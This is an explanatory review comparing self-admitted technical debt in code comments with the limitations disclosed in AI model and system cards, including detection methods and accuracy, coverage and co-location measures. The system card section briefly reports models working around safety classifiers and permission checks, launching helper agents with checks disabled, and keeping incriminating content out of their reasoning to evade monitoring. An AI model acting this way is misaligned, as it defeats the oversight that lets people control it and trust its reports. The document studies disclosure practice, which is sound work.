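# Self-admitted technical debt and the known limitations listed in AI model cards and system cards

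## What developers admit in code and in AI documentation

Software developers often note in the code itself that part of it is unfinished, fragile or wrong. Researchers call such a note self-admitted technical debt. Since 2014 they have studied where these notes appear, how they relate to problems found by other means, and whether anyone fixes the problems they describe. AI developers make similar disclosures in model cards and system cards, which accompany a model and describe its known limitations, among other things. In both cases the people best placed to know have disclosed part of what is wrong, and readers have to judge from that how much else is wrong.

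### Technical debt and its admission

Technical debt is a shortcut in software that saves work now and makes later work harder or riskier. A programmer in a hurry might copy the same twenty lines into three places instead of writing one shared routine. Every later correction must then be made three times, and someone will eventually miss one. Ward Cunningham, who coined the metaphor, traces it in *Papers, Talks and Position Statements* to a 1992 conference report on WyCash, a large financial application. In that report he wrote, "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt." The extra work on later changes is the interest, and rewriting the code properly repays the loan. In *Managing Technical Debt*, Eric Allman (2012) quotes Cunningham's sentence and adds that older code can carry debt too.

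Developers can take on technical debt without noticing. Self-admitted technical debt (SATD) is the part they noticed and acknowledged in writing, usually in a comment, a plain-language note in the code that the computer ignores. Potdar and Shihab introduced the term in 2014. *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019) reports that they extracted 101,762 comments from four large open-source projects and found admissions in up to 31% of a project's files. Some comments used standard markers such as "fixme" or "hack", while others expressed doubt less formally ("hope everything will work"). The survey quotes "TODO: - This method is too complex, lets break it up" from ArgoUML, a program for drawing software designs, and "Hack to allow entire URL to be provided in host field" from JMeter, a tool that tests how servers cope with heavy traffic.

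Neither comment reports a wrong result. The ArgoUML method may work well but be hard to change. This is fairly typical, since Sierra and colleagues put design and requirement debt (roughly, poor structure and unfinished functions) at more than 90% of admissions.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a document published with an AI model that covers its uses, test results and limitations. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a one- to two-page record with nine sections. Other researchers had already shown that commercial face recognition made more errors on darker-skinned women, but buyers could have learned little about this from the makers' documentation.

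Limits can appear in several of the nine sections. "Intended Use" covers out-of-scope uses, which can be as narrow as one of the paper's examples, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). "Ethical Considerations" covers risks and harms, and "Caveats and Recommendations" covers anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data. A reader who skips to the caveats can miss something important. In the paper's sample card for a smile detector, the test results show that it wrongly labels older men as smiling far more often than other groups. The caveats discuss race, skin type and the coding of gender, but do not mention older men.

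The system card came a little later. In 2022, Meta published a prototype for the software that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. It explained in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) that a card on any single model gives an incomplete picture, because a product combines several models with other technology. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) sets out the underlying proposal, an overview of the components and how they interact. OpenAI and Anthropic now use the name for a much longer report on a new model or product, which covers safety tests, safeguards and remaining problems.

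These reports may not have a limitations section. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) runs to more than 200 pages, and no heading in its table of contents contains the word "limitations". Its admissions appear in the executive summary, a section on the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers, a section on possible blind spots of an automated audit, and elsewhere. One of the plainest admissions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is near the top, where OpenAI says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

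Admissions vary greatly in how specific they are. A specific admission describes what fails, under which conditions and, at best, how often. Anthropic reports that during internal use the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Other admissions are generic caveats that would apply to almost any model. For example, the known limitations entry in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* begins with a warning that the model may show some of the general limitations of foundation models, the large multi-purpose models on which most current AI products are built.

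### Comments and limitations entries side by side

Treating a limitations entry like a code comment is an analogy that no published work appears to have drawn before, though several come close. *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems* (Bogner et al., 2021) extended the debt metaphor to AI and added types such as "ethics debt", which builds up when developers neglect fairness or transparency. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo et al., 2026) reviewed 60 studies and sorted 31 types of AI debt by root cause. Both papers study the debt itself rather than what developers disclose about it.

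A code comment typically has one author, someone who was working on or reading the code that day. *Who (Self) Admits Technical Debt?*, a 2020 study, notes that Potdar and Shihab never required the person who admits the debt to have written the code, despite the word "self", and examines five open-source Java projects to see how often the two people differ. A company publishes a system card under its own name, but many people contribute to it, and whoever first observed a failure probably does not have the final say on how the card describes it.

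Developers write code comments for their colleagues. Half of the developers surveyed by Cassee, Di Penta and colleagues (2022) thought it better to discuss self-admitted technical debt on an issue tracker, a project's shared list of open problems, than in the code, but most people who read the tracker could also fix the fault. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a much wider public, including policymakers, organisations choosing a product and individuals affected by a model's decisions, and most of these readers cannot fix the model. The difference is smaller on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) point out in *Model Cards Revisited* that AI engineers there write cards for the models they release and read cards for the models they build on.

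The analogy between code comments and model cards is weakest in how precisely each locates a fault. A comment sits beside the lines it describes, so a researcher can open the file and look at them. A model's tendency to invent facts can't be traced to a line of code, so the best a card can offer is a condition, such as a language or a type of request, under which a tester can try to reproduce the failure. Some entries don't offer even that. In its card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots, Google DeepMind (2026) fills the entry on known limitations with a pointer to the card of a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

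A "TODO" takes seconds to type and rarely embarrasses anyone. An entry in a public card can put off customers or help attackers find a weakness. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders may read a documented hazard as proof of negligence. These risks are one reason developers stay silent about known problems, and they may also make the entries that do appear less frank. Puhlfürß and colleagues examined ten model cards and found that developers gave the most space to capabilities and acknowledged limitations and risks only superficially. The researchers suspected that some developers see cards as marketing.

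Programmers normally have no obligation to admit technical debt in code comments. Cards also began as a voluntary practice, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration observed in *AI System Disclosures* that they varied widely in breadth and depth. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publicly disclosing its models' limitations, but Fortune (2025) reported the following April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro but not its card. Disclosure has since become partly a matter of law. Anthropic refers in its September 2026 card to a compliance framework that it maintains for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Such a duty makes an empty limitations section less likely, but it can do little to prevent one that contains only generic caveats. It also makes the mere presence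 of an admission weaker evidence of the writer's candour than an unprompted "FIXME" comment.

When a developer fixes an admitted fault, the comment describing it becomes false and should be deleted. The repair, called repayment, and the deletion are separate events, and the project's version history normally preserves both. Cards record repairs less completely. Developers often fix a model by releasing a new one with its own card, and the reader has to compare the two. Mitchell and colleagues made that comparison easy in their sample card for a toxic-comment classifier by showing results for versions 1 and 5 together. Version 1 performed poorly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better.

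Companies also edit cards after publication. OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card in its first month, including corrected scores on a health test and a fuller account of what its alignment tests cannot establish. Two days after publishing the *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic posted a revision that reflected a change to one of its safeguards. The company removed a footnote about models with the earlier safeguard, saying it was no longer relevant, and recorded the removal in a changelog. Without the changelog, later readers would not have known the footnote had existed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found few cards that log failures and fixes over time. They propose numbered hazards, modelled on the public catalogue of software security flaws, so that readers could follow a problem from discovery to fix.

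A model card most resembles a code comment admitting debt when the developer of a small open model writes it alone, for other developers, with little trouble, and a frontier system card resembles one least. The problems themselves also differ. Technical debt implies a shortcut that someone could have avoided and knows how to undo, but many limitations of AI models are not shortcuts, and nobody yet knows how to fix some of them. Percentages measured on code comments are therefore poor evidence about cards. The methods transfer better, because counting admissions, matching them to problems that other people found and following them over time require only a written statement and something to check it against.

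### Accuracy, coverage and co-location

Admissions can track deficiencies in three ways, and a document can do well on one and badly on another. Accuracy is the share of admissions that correspond to a real deficiency. Coverage is the share of independent findings that the developer had already admitted, where independent findings are deficiencies that a tool, an outside tester, a user or an incident revealed without help from the admission. Co-location is the tendency of unadmitted deficiencies to be more common near admitted ones than elsewhere. A simple measure of it is the number of unadmitted findings per area with an admission, divided by the number per area without one. A ratio of 1 means that the location of admissions doesn't help predict where the unadmitted deficiencies are.

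The counts below are invented. They describe two possible cards for the same imaginary model, whose uses fall into 20 areas, such as translation and medical advice. Outside testers have made 60 independent findings about the model.

| | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 10 | 80 |
| Admissions that match a real deficiency | 9 | 44 |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **55%** |
| Independent findings already admitted | 6 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
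| **Coverage** | **10%** | **67%** |
| Unadmitted findings in areas with an admission | 27 in 5 areas (5.4 each) | 15 in 15 areas (1.0 each) |
| Unadmitted findings in areas without one | 27 in 15 areas (1.8 each) | 5 in 5 areas (1.0 each) |
| **Co-location** | **3.0** | **1.0** |

Each entry in card A is reliable, but the card is nearly useless as an inventory because it omits nine out of ten findings. It still helps testers decide where to look, since unadmitted problems are three times as dense in the five areas where it contains an admission. A tester with one free afternoon should spend it in those areas. Card B lists two thirds of what the testers found, but it also has 36 entries that match no real problem, and its admissions don't help locate the other 20 findings.

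Coverage and accuracy are meaningful only when a specific admission matches a specific finding. A generic caveat such as "may produce errors" matches every possible error, so an analyst who counts it as an admission would find perfect coverage and accuracy in a card that gives readers no useful information.

Coverage also depends on where outside testers look. If they read the card first and concentrate on the subjects it lists, they will find more of the problems the developer admitted and more problems nearby, making both coverage and co-location look better than they are.

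Co-location is the hardest of the three to carry over from code. Programmers divide their work into files, so "near" can mean "in the same file". A model's behaviour has no such ready-made divisions, so the analyst has to choose them. If a card lists wrong drug doses as a limitation and a tester finds that the model misses symptoms, the two are near each other when the analyst treats "medical advice" as one area, but not when dosage and diagnosis are separate areas.

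## Collecting admissions and sorting them

Accuracy, coverage and co-location all depend on a list of admissions, so any error in the list affects all three. A large project can contain tens of thousands of comments, and reading them all is impractical, so researchers rely on programs that predict which comments admit debt.

### Finding admissions in code comments

Precision and recall measure how well such a program finds admissions. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are admissions, and recall is the share of all admissions that the program flags. Neither measures accuracy, meaning whether the admitted fault exists. A program that flags "TODO: fix the date bug" has correctly found an admission even if the date code works.

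Potdar and Shihab did the first search by reading comments themselves, and drew up a list of 62 recurring words and phrases, such as "ugly", "give up" and "get rid of this", that a program could look for. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *MAT*, tried the list on ten open-source Java projects in which other researchers had already labelled the comments by hand. Most of the comments it flagged were admissions, but it found only 7% of all the admissions. Fixed phrases are too rigid to catch variations in wording. For example, the list contains "remove this code", so it missed an ArgoUML comment beginning "todo remove this old implementation".

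Guo and colleagues' own method, MAT, looks for just four tags: TODO, FIXME, XXX and HACK. Programmers use these as reminders, and many code editors gather them into a task list. MAT needs no training and found 65% of the admissions on average, ranging from 93% in ArgoUML to 21% in the text editor jEdit, where developers seldom used the tags. It misses any admission written without a tag, such as "hope everything will work".

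Trained classifiers are meant to catch those too. They learn from hand-labelled comments which words tend to signal an admission, then use this to classify comments in a new project. Guo and colleagues compared three classifiers with the two word lists, taking the neural network's scores from its developers' paper.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 62 phrases | 72.9% | 7.0% |
| Four task tags (MAT) | 88.8% | 65.0% |
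| Maximum entropy classifier | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| Text-mining classifier | 76.1% | 65.5% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 76.2% |

The neural network found the most admissions but raised more false alarms than MAT. The other two classifiers did little or no better than MAT's search for four words. All three depend on training comments that resemble the ones they will later classify, which causes a problem discussed below.

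Language models are the newest option, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *Binary and multi-class classification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, Arcelli Fontana, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 earlier detection studies and then built a detector on a language model. The detector outperformed the classifiers they compared it with. *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025) found that proprietary language models had very high recall but very low precision on comments in test code, which checks that other code works. The models missed few admissions but flagged so many ordinary comments that someone would still have had to read through them to find the admissions.

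### Density and diffusion

Once a program has flagged the comments, researchers usually report two measures:

- Density = SATD comments ÷ all comments
- Diffusion = files with at least one SATD comment ÷ all files

Suppose a project has 100 files and 1,000 comments, 40 of which are admissions. Its density is 4%. Its diffusion is 2% if all 40 admissions are in two files, and 40% if each is in a different file.

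The density of admissions depends on which comments are counted. The ten Java projects contain 259,229 comments, but before labelling them, researchers removed licence notices, disabled code and other text unlikely to contain an admission, which left 37,056. The 2,812 admissions they found are 7.6% of the filtered comments and 1.1% of the full set. Densities from two studies are comparable only if both used the same filters.

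*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) avoided that problem by applying the same procedure to three kinds of software. The study used 159 repositories (project folders with their full history) of software built around large language models (LLMs), 159 of older machine-learning (ML) software and 159 of other software, all in Python. The LLM projects date from November 2022 or later, while the ML projects come from an earlier study's 2015–2021 collection.

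| | LLM | ML | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 502,592 | 153,602 | 120,791 |
| Comments flagged as SATD | 19,875 | 6,293 | 3,896 |
| **Density** | **3.95%** | **4.10%** | **3.23%** |
| Files with SATD, over the project's history | 45.7% | 53.4% | 50.8% |

The last row is close to diffusion but not the same. It covers 38,417 LLM files, more than the 19,875 admissions now in the code could occupy, so it must include files that no longer contain admissions. In this row, LLM software has the smallest share of affected files, although other software has the lowest density.

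Selvanayagam and colleagues used a text-mining classifier to find admissions of debt, and concluded that developers admit debt in LLM projects at about the same rate as in ML projects, even though the LLM projects are younger. When they checked a sample of the comments it flagged by hand, 166 of the 377 from LLM repositories were not admissions. This false-positive rate of 44% is nearly double the rate Guo and colleagues found for the text-mining classifier they tested on Java projects.

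The correction is simple arithmetic. If only 211 of every 377 flagged comments are real, the LLM density falls from 3.95% to about 2.2%, or somewhere between 2.0% and 2.4% allowing for the size of the sample. That still leaves out the admissions the detector missed. The full formula is:

True density = measured density × precision ÷ recall

Nobody measured recall on these repositories. If it matched the 65.5% from the Java projects, the true density would be about 3.4%, close to the published figure, because the false alarms and misses would largely cancel out. But they would cancel only by chance, so readers can't assume that they do.

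The comparison between groups is less reliable than the individual densities. The hand-checked sample came only from LLM repositories, so the error rate for the other two groups is unknown. If it were 44% in every group, all three densities would shrink in proportion and keep their order. But the detector was trained on older, conventional software and may well make fewer errors there. If fewer than about 31% of the flagged comments in other software were false alarms, other software would have a higher density of correctly flagged admissions than LLM software, reversing their order. The study's significance tests don't rule this out, because they use the flagged counts and account for chance, not for differences in the detector's error rate between groups.

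Selvanayagam and colleagues set aside 68 of the 211 admissions in the sample, nearly a third, because they consisted of little more than the word "TODO" or lacked the context needed to identify the debt. Of the 143 they could classify, 32 belonged to types they considered specific to LLM software. One of these was "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3" (a tokenizer splits text into the units a model reads).

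### Admissions outside the code

Even a perfect detector finds only what developers wrote in the place it searches. In *Beyond the Code*, Xavier, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) started from issue trackers rather than code comments. They collected 286 issues that developers in five open-source projects had labelled as technical debt and later closed, meaning someone had dealt with the problem. For 167 of these issues, all from Microsoft's code editor VS Code or the code-hosting platform GitLab, they could follow a link to the code change that closed the issue. They reasoned that a comment admitting the same debt should disappear in that change, so they searched the deleted lines for admissions.

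They found one in 48 of the 167 cases, or 29%. A study confined to code comments would have missed the other 71%.

The 29% figure is rough. It is too low because a comment that a developer forgot to delete would not have counted. But the search also relied on another text-mining detector, and some of its hits look like false alarms. Of the examples that Xavier and colleagues print, one only invites readers to send improvements to a different repository, another explains how to move projects before a software update, and neither admits a shortcut. The study also covers only debt that developers repaid, and they may document unrepaired debt differently. Still, the error would have to be enormous for comments alone to look like a full record of what developers admit.

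A developer may describe an AI model's weakness in a technical report, a blog post or a reply on a discussion page and never add it to the model's card. An analyst who reads only the card will count that weakness as unadmitted. It's therefore worth deciding, before measuring coverage, which documents count, and applying the same rule to every model.

### Collecting admissions from model cards

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) is the largest attempt to do for model cards what SATD researchers do for code. They downloaded every card on Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. Very little material remained after the successive filtering steps.

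| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 64,116 |
| Sections still holding the template text | 52,983 |
| Cards with actual risk content | 9,668 |
| Risk mentions in those cards, with repeats | 37,401 |
| **Distinct risks after cleaning** | **2,863** |

Hugging Face's model card template has a risk section with placeholder text asking developers to fill in the details. More than four in five of the risk sections contained only this placeholder. Most of the other sections without risk information referred readers to a different card. Only about 2% of all cards said anything about risk. Unedited template text isn't an admission, unlike a bare "TODO", which at least records that a programmer saw something wrong. Counting section headings would therefore overstate the number of admissions.

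Rao and colleagues then removed duplicate sections, keeping the version from the most downloaded card, which left 2,672. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract each risk as a short phrase with a verb and an object. In a test on 50 cards, its output agreed with human readers 90% of the time. Software merged phrases that were nearly identical in wording and meaning, and two of the researchers reviewed the rest by hand, reducing the list from 3,588 risks to 2,863.

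That final number counts different warnings, so a caveat that appears on a thousand cards counts once. The 37,401 mentions are the right data for measuring how common each warning is, and Rao and colleagues went back to them when they compared developers' concerns with recorded incidents.

Of all 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates. Many of these are unedited templates, but developers also copy real text, often because they have fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's model and carried over its card. The copied warning may not fit the new model. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content. A toxicity warning that was adequate for the parent would badly understate the problem in such a model. A copied admission is therefore evidence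 about the original model, and shouldn't be treated as evidence about the fine-tuned model unless someone has tested that model.

Tang and colleagues also interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. The developers were unsure what they ought to disclose, how to measure it, and whether the job was theirs or that of whoever built the underlying model. This uncertainty may explain some of the empty sections.

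*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 32,111 Hugging Face cards from October 2022 and found a limitations section in 17.4% of them, and in 39% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. Rao and colleagues reanalysed the same cards and found a risk section in 17.3%, against 14% in 2024. Those figures count section headings. By their count, the share of cards with real risk content fell further, from about 13% in 2022 (4,179 cards) to 2% in 2024. (They also give a higher total for 2022, which would make that year's share 16%.) The number of cards with such content more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

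The closest thing to a newer count comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They used a tool to convert the public documentation of 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, into machine-readable inventories. The tool recorded technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

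These percentages can't extend the trend from 2022 and 2024, because Erfan and colleagues left out the little-used models that make up most of Hugging Face, and popular models tend to have fuller cards. Their tool also has gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe when the card for the well-known Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a section on it. The tool may have missed limitations in the same way. It may also have overcounted them, since a filled field need not contain anything useful. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text.

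Small samples of popular cards show better coverage. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang read 100 Hugging Face cards for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) and graded the coverage of each subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The cards often mentioned limitations but seldom covered them in detail. The researchers also counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a program that searches for particular headings will miss some relevant sections.

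### Sorting what the cards say

Popular cards contain more text about limitations, but much of it is disclaimers. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers in 89% of the limitations sections among the top 100 cards, compared with 12% across all cards. Counting words or sections would not show this difference, so an analyst needs to sort the individual statements. Six codes cover most of what cards contain.

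| Code | What the statement tells the reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific admission | What fails, and when | Problems with "texts longer than 128 tokens" (Rao and colleagues) |
| Measured rate | How often it fails | Helper agents launched with checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (Anthropic) |
| Generic caveat | Nothing particular to this model | "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models" (Rao and colleagues) |
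| Untested area | Where the developer has not looked | No results by race or skin type (sample card for a smile detector) |
| Problem said to be fixed | What an earlier version got wrong | Better results than version 1 on sentences containing "gay" or "lesbian" (sample card for a toxic-comment classifier) |
| Use advised against | What not to do with the model | "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool" (Liang and colleagues) |

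The examples from Rao and colleagues and from Liang and colleagues come from the cards of open models on Hugging Face. Anthropic's example comes from a closed model's system card, and Mitchell and colleagues wrote the two sample cards.

Each statement should get its own code, because one section can mix a precise failure with several vague warnings. If two codes fit, the coder should choose the more informative one, so a specific admission that includes a number is coded as a measured rate. It's best to code the card's own sentence rather than a shortened version, because phrases like those GPT-4o produced for the Catalog can lose the condition that made the original specific.

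Only specific admissions and measured rates can go straight into the calculation of accuracy and coverage, because a tester can check for the stated failure. A claimed fix is also testable, but counting it as an admission would penalise a developer whose repair worked, since the tester would no longer find the deficiency. If a developer states that an area is untested and a tester later finds a fault there, the developer deserves some credit for the warning, but less than for disclosing the fault itself.

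Advice against a use is harder to classify. A developer who advises against using a model for medical diagnosis may have seen it give dangerous answers, or may never have tested it for that and want to limit legal liability. The wording is the same in both cases, so unless the card gives a reason, the analyst should record the advice without inferring a deficiency from it.

Some statements sound more specific than they are. Liang and colleagues quote this warning from a card: "it may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model". BERT is an older language model on which many others are built. The warning belongs with the generic caveats because it would fit any of those models and doesn't identify a single bias that a tester could check. A hurried coder might accept it as a specific admission because it mentions a particular model and a mechanism.

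Coders will reasonably disagree about cases like this, so two people should code the same statements separately and report how often they agreed before settling their differences. In a trial round on code comments, Selvanayagam and colleagues' two coders agreed without discussion on 60 of 70. The remaining 10 would hardly change an average over thousands of comments, but a single card might contain only ten specific admissions, and reclassifying two could change its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

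## Comparing admitted debt in code with problems found by other means

Researchers have compared developers' admissions with four kinds of independent evidence: warnings from code-scanning tools, known types of security weakness, bugs that developers fixed later, and test results. All four miss real problems and some raise false alarms, so a mismatch with a comment doesn't show that the comment is wrong.

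### Warnings about code quality

A static analysis tool searches source code for known bad patterns without running it. SonarQube, one of the most popular, sorts its warnings into bugs, security vulnerabilities and code smells. A code smell is a sign of poor structure in code that may work correctly, such as an overlong method (a named block of code that does one job). SonarQube estimates how many minutes the repairs in each group would take.

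Rantala and colleagues compared these estimates with developers' comments in 33 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation (summarised in Nakamura, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code*). They compared each project just before and just after every commit (a saved set of changes) that added or deleted a comment containing "TODO" or "FIXME". The projects were not using SonarQube at the time, so its warnings can't have prompted the comments.

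When developers added comments admitting debt, the estimated time to repair code smells tended to rise, but the estimates for bugs and vulnerabilities showed no statistically significant relationship. This fits earlier studies, which found that most admissions concern poor structure or unfinished functions. When developers deleted such comments, the estimates for both code smells and bugs tended to fall.

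The results for individual types of warning were less clear. Within files, 13 types were significantly related to new comments and 22 to deleted ones. Six types were in both groups, and each changed in the same direction whether a comment was added or deleted. Warnings like these, which concern complexity and dead code among other things, may show only that someone was working on the file.

Comments and warnings can both increase without describing the same problems. To check whether they did, Rantala and colleagues read a random sample of 385 new comments. They counted a comment as next to a warning if it was inside the code that SonarQube had flagged or on the lines just before or after it. Of the 385 comments, 138 (35.8%) were next to a warning, but only 56 (14.5%) described the problem the warning was about.

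The 14.5% is the share of admissions that SonarQube could confirm, and their true accuracy could be far higher. The other 85% are not false admissions, because SonarQube can't detect a missing feature or a developer's plan to replace a library next year. The comments that matched a warning were mostly concrete instructions such as "throw an exception", while many of the others described deeper problems or future plans.

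The sample is less informative about coverage, because the researchers started from comments rather than warnings. They report that many types of warning had no comment near them. The main exception was warnings about old code that someone had disabled but not deleted. Nearly 30% of these warnings had a comment beside them, and almost all of those comments described the problem.

Of the comments, 82 (21%) were next to a warning about a different problem. The study has no comparison figure for ordinary lines of code, which might be just as high, so this doesn't establish that admitted and unadmitted problems cluster. The most common nearby warning was that a method was too complex. Every comment inside such a method counted as next to the warning, although only two mentioned the complexity. The result also depends on how "next to" is defined. In an earlier study, de Lima and colleagues counted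 any warning in the same block of code, including the blocks nested inside it, which would match each comment with many more warnings.

Rantala and colleagues explain their results by comparing the code to a house with a broken window. A neglected house is likely to have a leaking roof too, but the window didn't cause the leak and mending it won't stop the leak. In software, the shared cause might be a tight deadline, an inexperienced developer or an overly complicated system. This would explain why comments and code smells increase together but seldom describe the same fault. The study did not test this hypothesis. If it's correct, a comment is more useful as a sign of a neglected area than as a description of what is wrong there.

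Other comparisons with code smells give it mixed support. Nakamura and colleagues cite a study of ten projects in which 69.7% of files with admitted debt had at least one of three kinds of code smell. That percentage also has to be compared with the one for files without admitted debt, particularly since larger files have more room for both comments and smells.

Nakamura and colleagues compared methods with and without admissions in the test code of 50 Java projects. Methods with admissions had more code smells, but the effect size was only 0.013, below the paper's threshold of 0.1 for a small effect. The difference was statistically significant only because the sample was large. Test smells, which are signs of badly designed tests, had no significant relationship with admissions. In test code, at least, an admission barely helps predict where tools will find other problems.

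### Security weaknesses

Security researchers can compare problems in more detail using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of more than 900 types of weakness, such as failing to check a user's input. In *WeakSATD*, Russo, Camilli and Mock (2022) turned examples from the catalogue into search rules and tried them on Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome. They searched the block of code that each admission referred to. In this preliminary study, 55% of the code with admissions contained weaknesses, of 14 types in total.

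This percentage has the same limitation as the 69.7% for code smells. If the rules also matched 55% of the blocks without admissions, the comments would not help locate the weaknesses.

Díaz Ferreyra, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Code Lines*, examined more closely whether comments and tools identify the same weaknesses. They used *MADE-WIC* (2024), a dataset of about 860,000 functions (named blocks of code) from 12 open-source projects. From one part of it they took 3,279 functions with admitted debt and searched the comments above them for 288 security terms such as "leak". This left 361 candidates, which two of the researchers read independently. After much discussion, the two agreed that 135 described a security problem. Their initial agreement score was only 0.34, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so two other readers might have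 chosen a noticeably different set.

The researchers then assigned catalogue types to the comments, which they managed for 115 of the 135, and ran three tools on the code.

| Source | Functions flagged | Types of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search rules from *WeakSATD* | 113 | 16 |
| Flawfinder | 24 | 8 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |
| **All three tools** | **114** | **24** |
| **Developers' comments** | **135** | **33** |

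The tools flagged 84% of the functions in which a developer had admitted a security problem. One set of rules flagged nearly all of these, since Flawfinder added only one function and Semgrep found nothing with its default settings.

It would be easy to take 84% as the accuracy of the admissions, but the tools and the developers were usually talking about different weaknesses. Together they produced 53 types, and only four came from both sources: buffer overflows, poor input checking, memory used after its release, and memory never released. The researchers also paired each type from a comment with each type that a tool had assigned to the same function. Of the 147 distinct pairs, they judged 6.42% closely related and 85.71% unrelated, and could not agree on another 8.16%. (The last two figures leave room for only nine related pairs, or 6.1%, so the published 6.42% is probably a slip.)

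Tools and developers can label the same function differently because they detect different problems. Flawfinder flags code that calls any of 222 functions that programmers often misuse, including one that copies text without checking that it fits in the space provided. A developer may be worried about what happens when the program runs. In one comment from the study, a developer warned that without a certain change "there would be a race condition", meaning two processes could use the same resource at once and corrupt it. This kind of fault depends on timing and is hard to see in the text of the code.

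Both labels can be right, since twenty lines of code can contain both an unsafe copy and a timing fault. The tool's label can also be a false alarm. The study compared the labels but didn't establish which weaknesses were real, so we can't tell from it how accurate either source is.

The 6.42% also understates how often the two sources agreed. Suppose a function's comment has one label, and the tools give the function four, one of which matches. The developer and the tools have found the same problem, but three of the four pairs count as mismatches. Counting each distinct pair only once distorts the figure further, because a match that occurs in ten functions has no more weight than a mismatch that occurs in one. The figure is good evidence that tools and comments provide different information, but it doesn't measure coverage or the share of functions in which they agree.

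For the 21 functions that none of the three tools flagged, the comment was the only warning. Examples include "TODO: Validate the QName" and "TODO: Should check and handle checksum." Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also surveyed 72 programmers with some security experience, who rated comments as more helpful than tools for fixing each of the five weaknesses they were asked about. The difference was statistically significant only for race conditions, which fits the examples from the code.

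The researchers chose only functions with a security admission, so the study can't show how many weaknesses there are in code without one, which is the main thing a reader would need to know to judge coverage or co-location. *MADE-WIC* labels its functions for both vulnerability and technical debt, so it may already have the data to compare code with and without admissions.

Code comments also contain only some of what developers admit about security. *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (2024), by some of the same researchers, classified 201 admissions that pointed to a catalogued weakness. Of these, 29 were in code comments, 123 were in issue trackers, and the rest were in commit messages and pull requests, where developers propose changes. This fits the small overlap between trackers and comments that Xavier and colleagues found for technical debt in general.

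### Bugs that developers fixed later

A bug fix is stronger evidence of a problem than a tool's warning, because a person looked at the fault and thought it worth repairing. But bug records omit faults that nobody has found yet.

Wehaibi, Shihab and Guerrouj (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Self-admitted Technical Debt on Software Quality*, compared files with and without admitted debt in five large projects. For each file, they calculated the share of its past changes that were bug fixes, which they identified by words such as "fix" and "crash" in the developers' descriptions. They also compared this share before and after the first admission, and traced fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs.

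The first two columns of figures below are Cliff's delta, a measure of the difference between two groups. For two files picked at random, one from each group, delta is the chance that the file with admissions has the higher share of bug fixes, minus the chance that it has the lower share. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference. The before-and-after column works the same way.

| Project | Files with admissions v. without | After the admission v. before | Changes touching a file with admissions that introduced a bug | Other changes that introduced a bug |
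|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 0.41 | 0.70 | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| Hadoop | −0.56 | 0.14 | 4.7% | 30.7% |
| Spark | −0.22 | 0.46 | 5.6% | 34.6% |
| Cassandra | −0.40 | 0.28 | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Tomcat | 0.09 | 0.76 | 5.3% | 20.2% |

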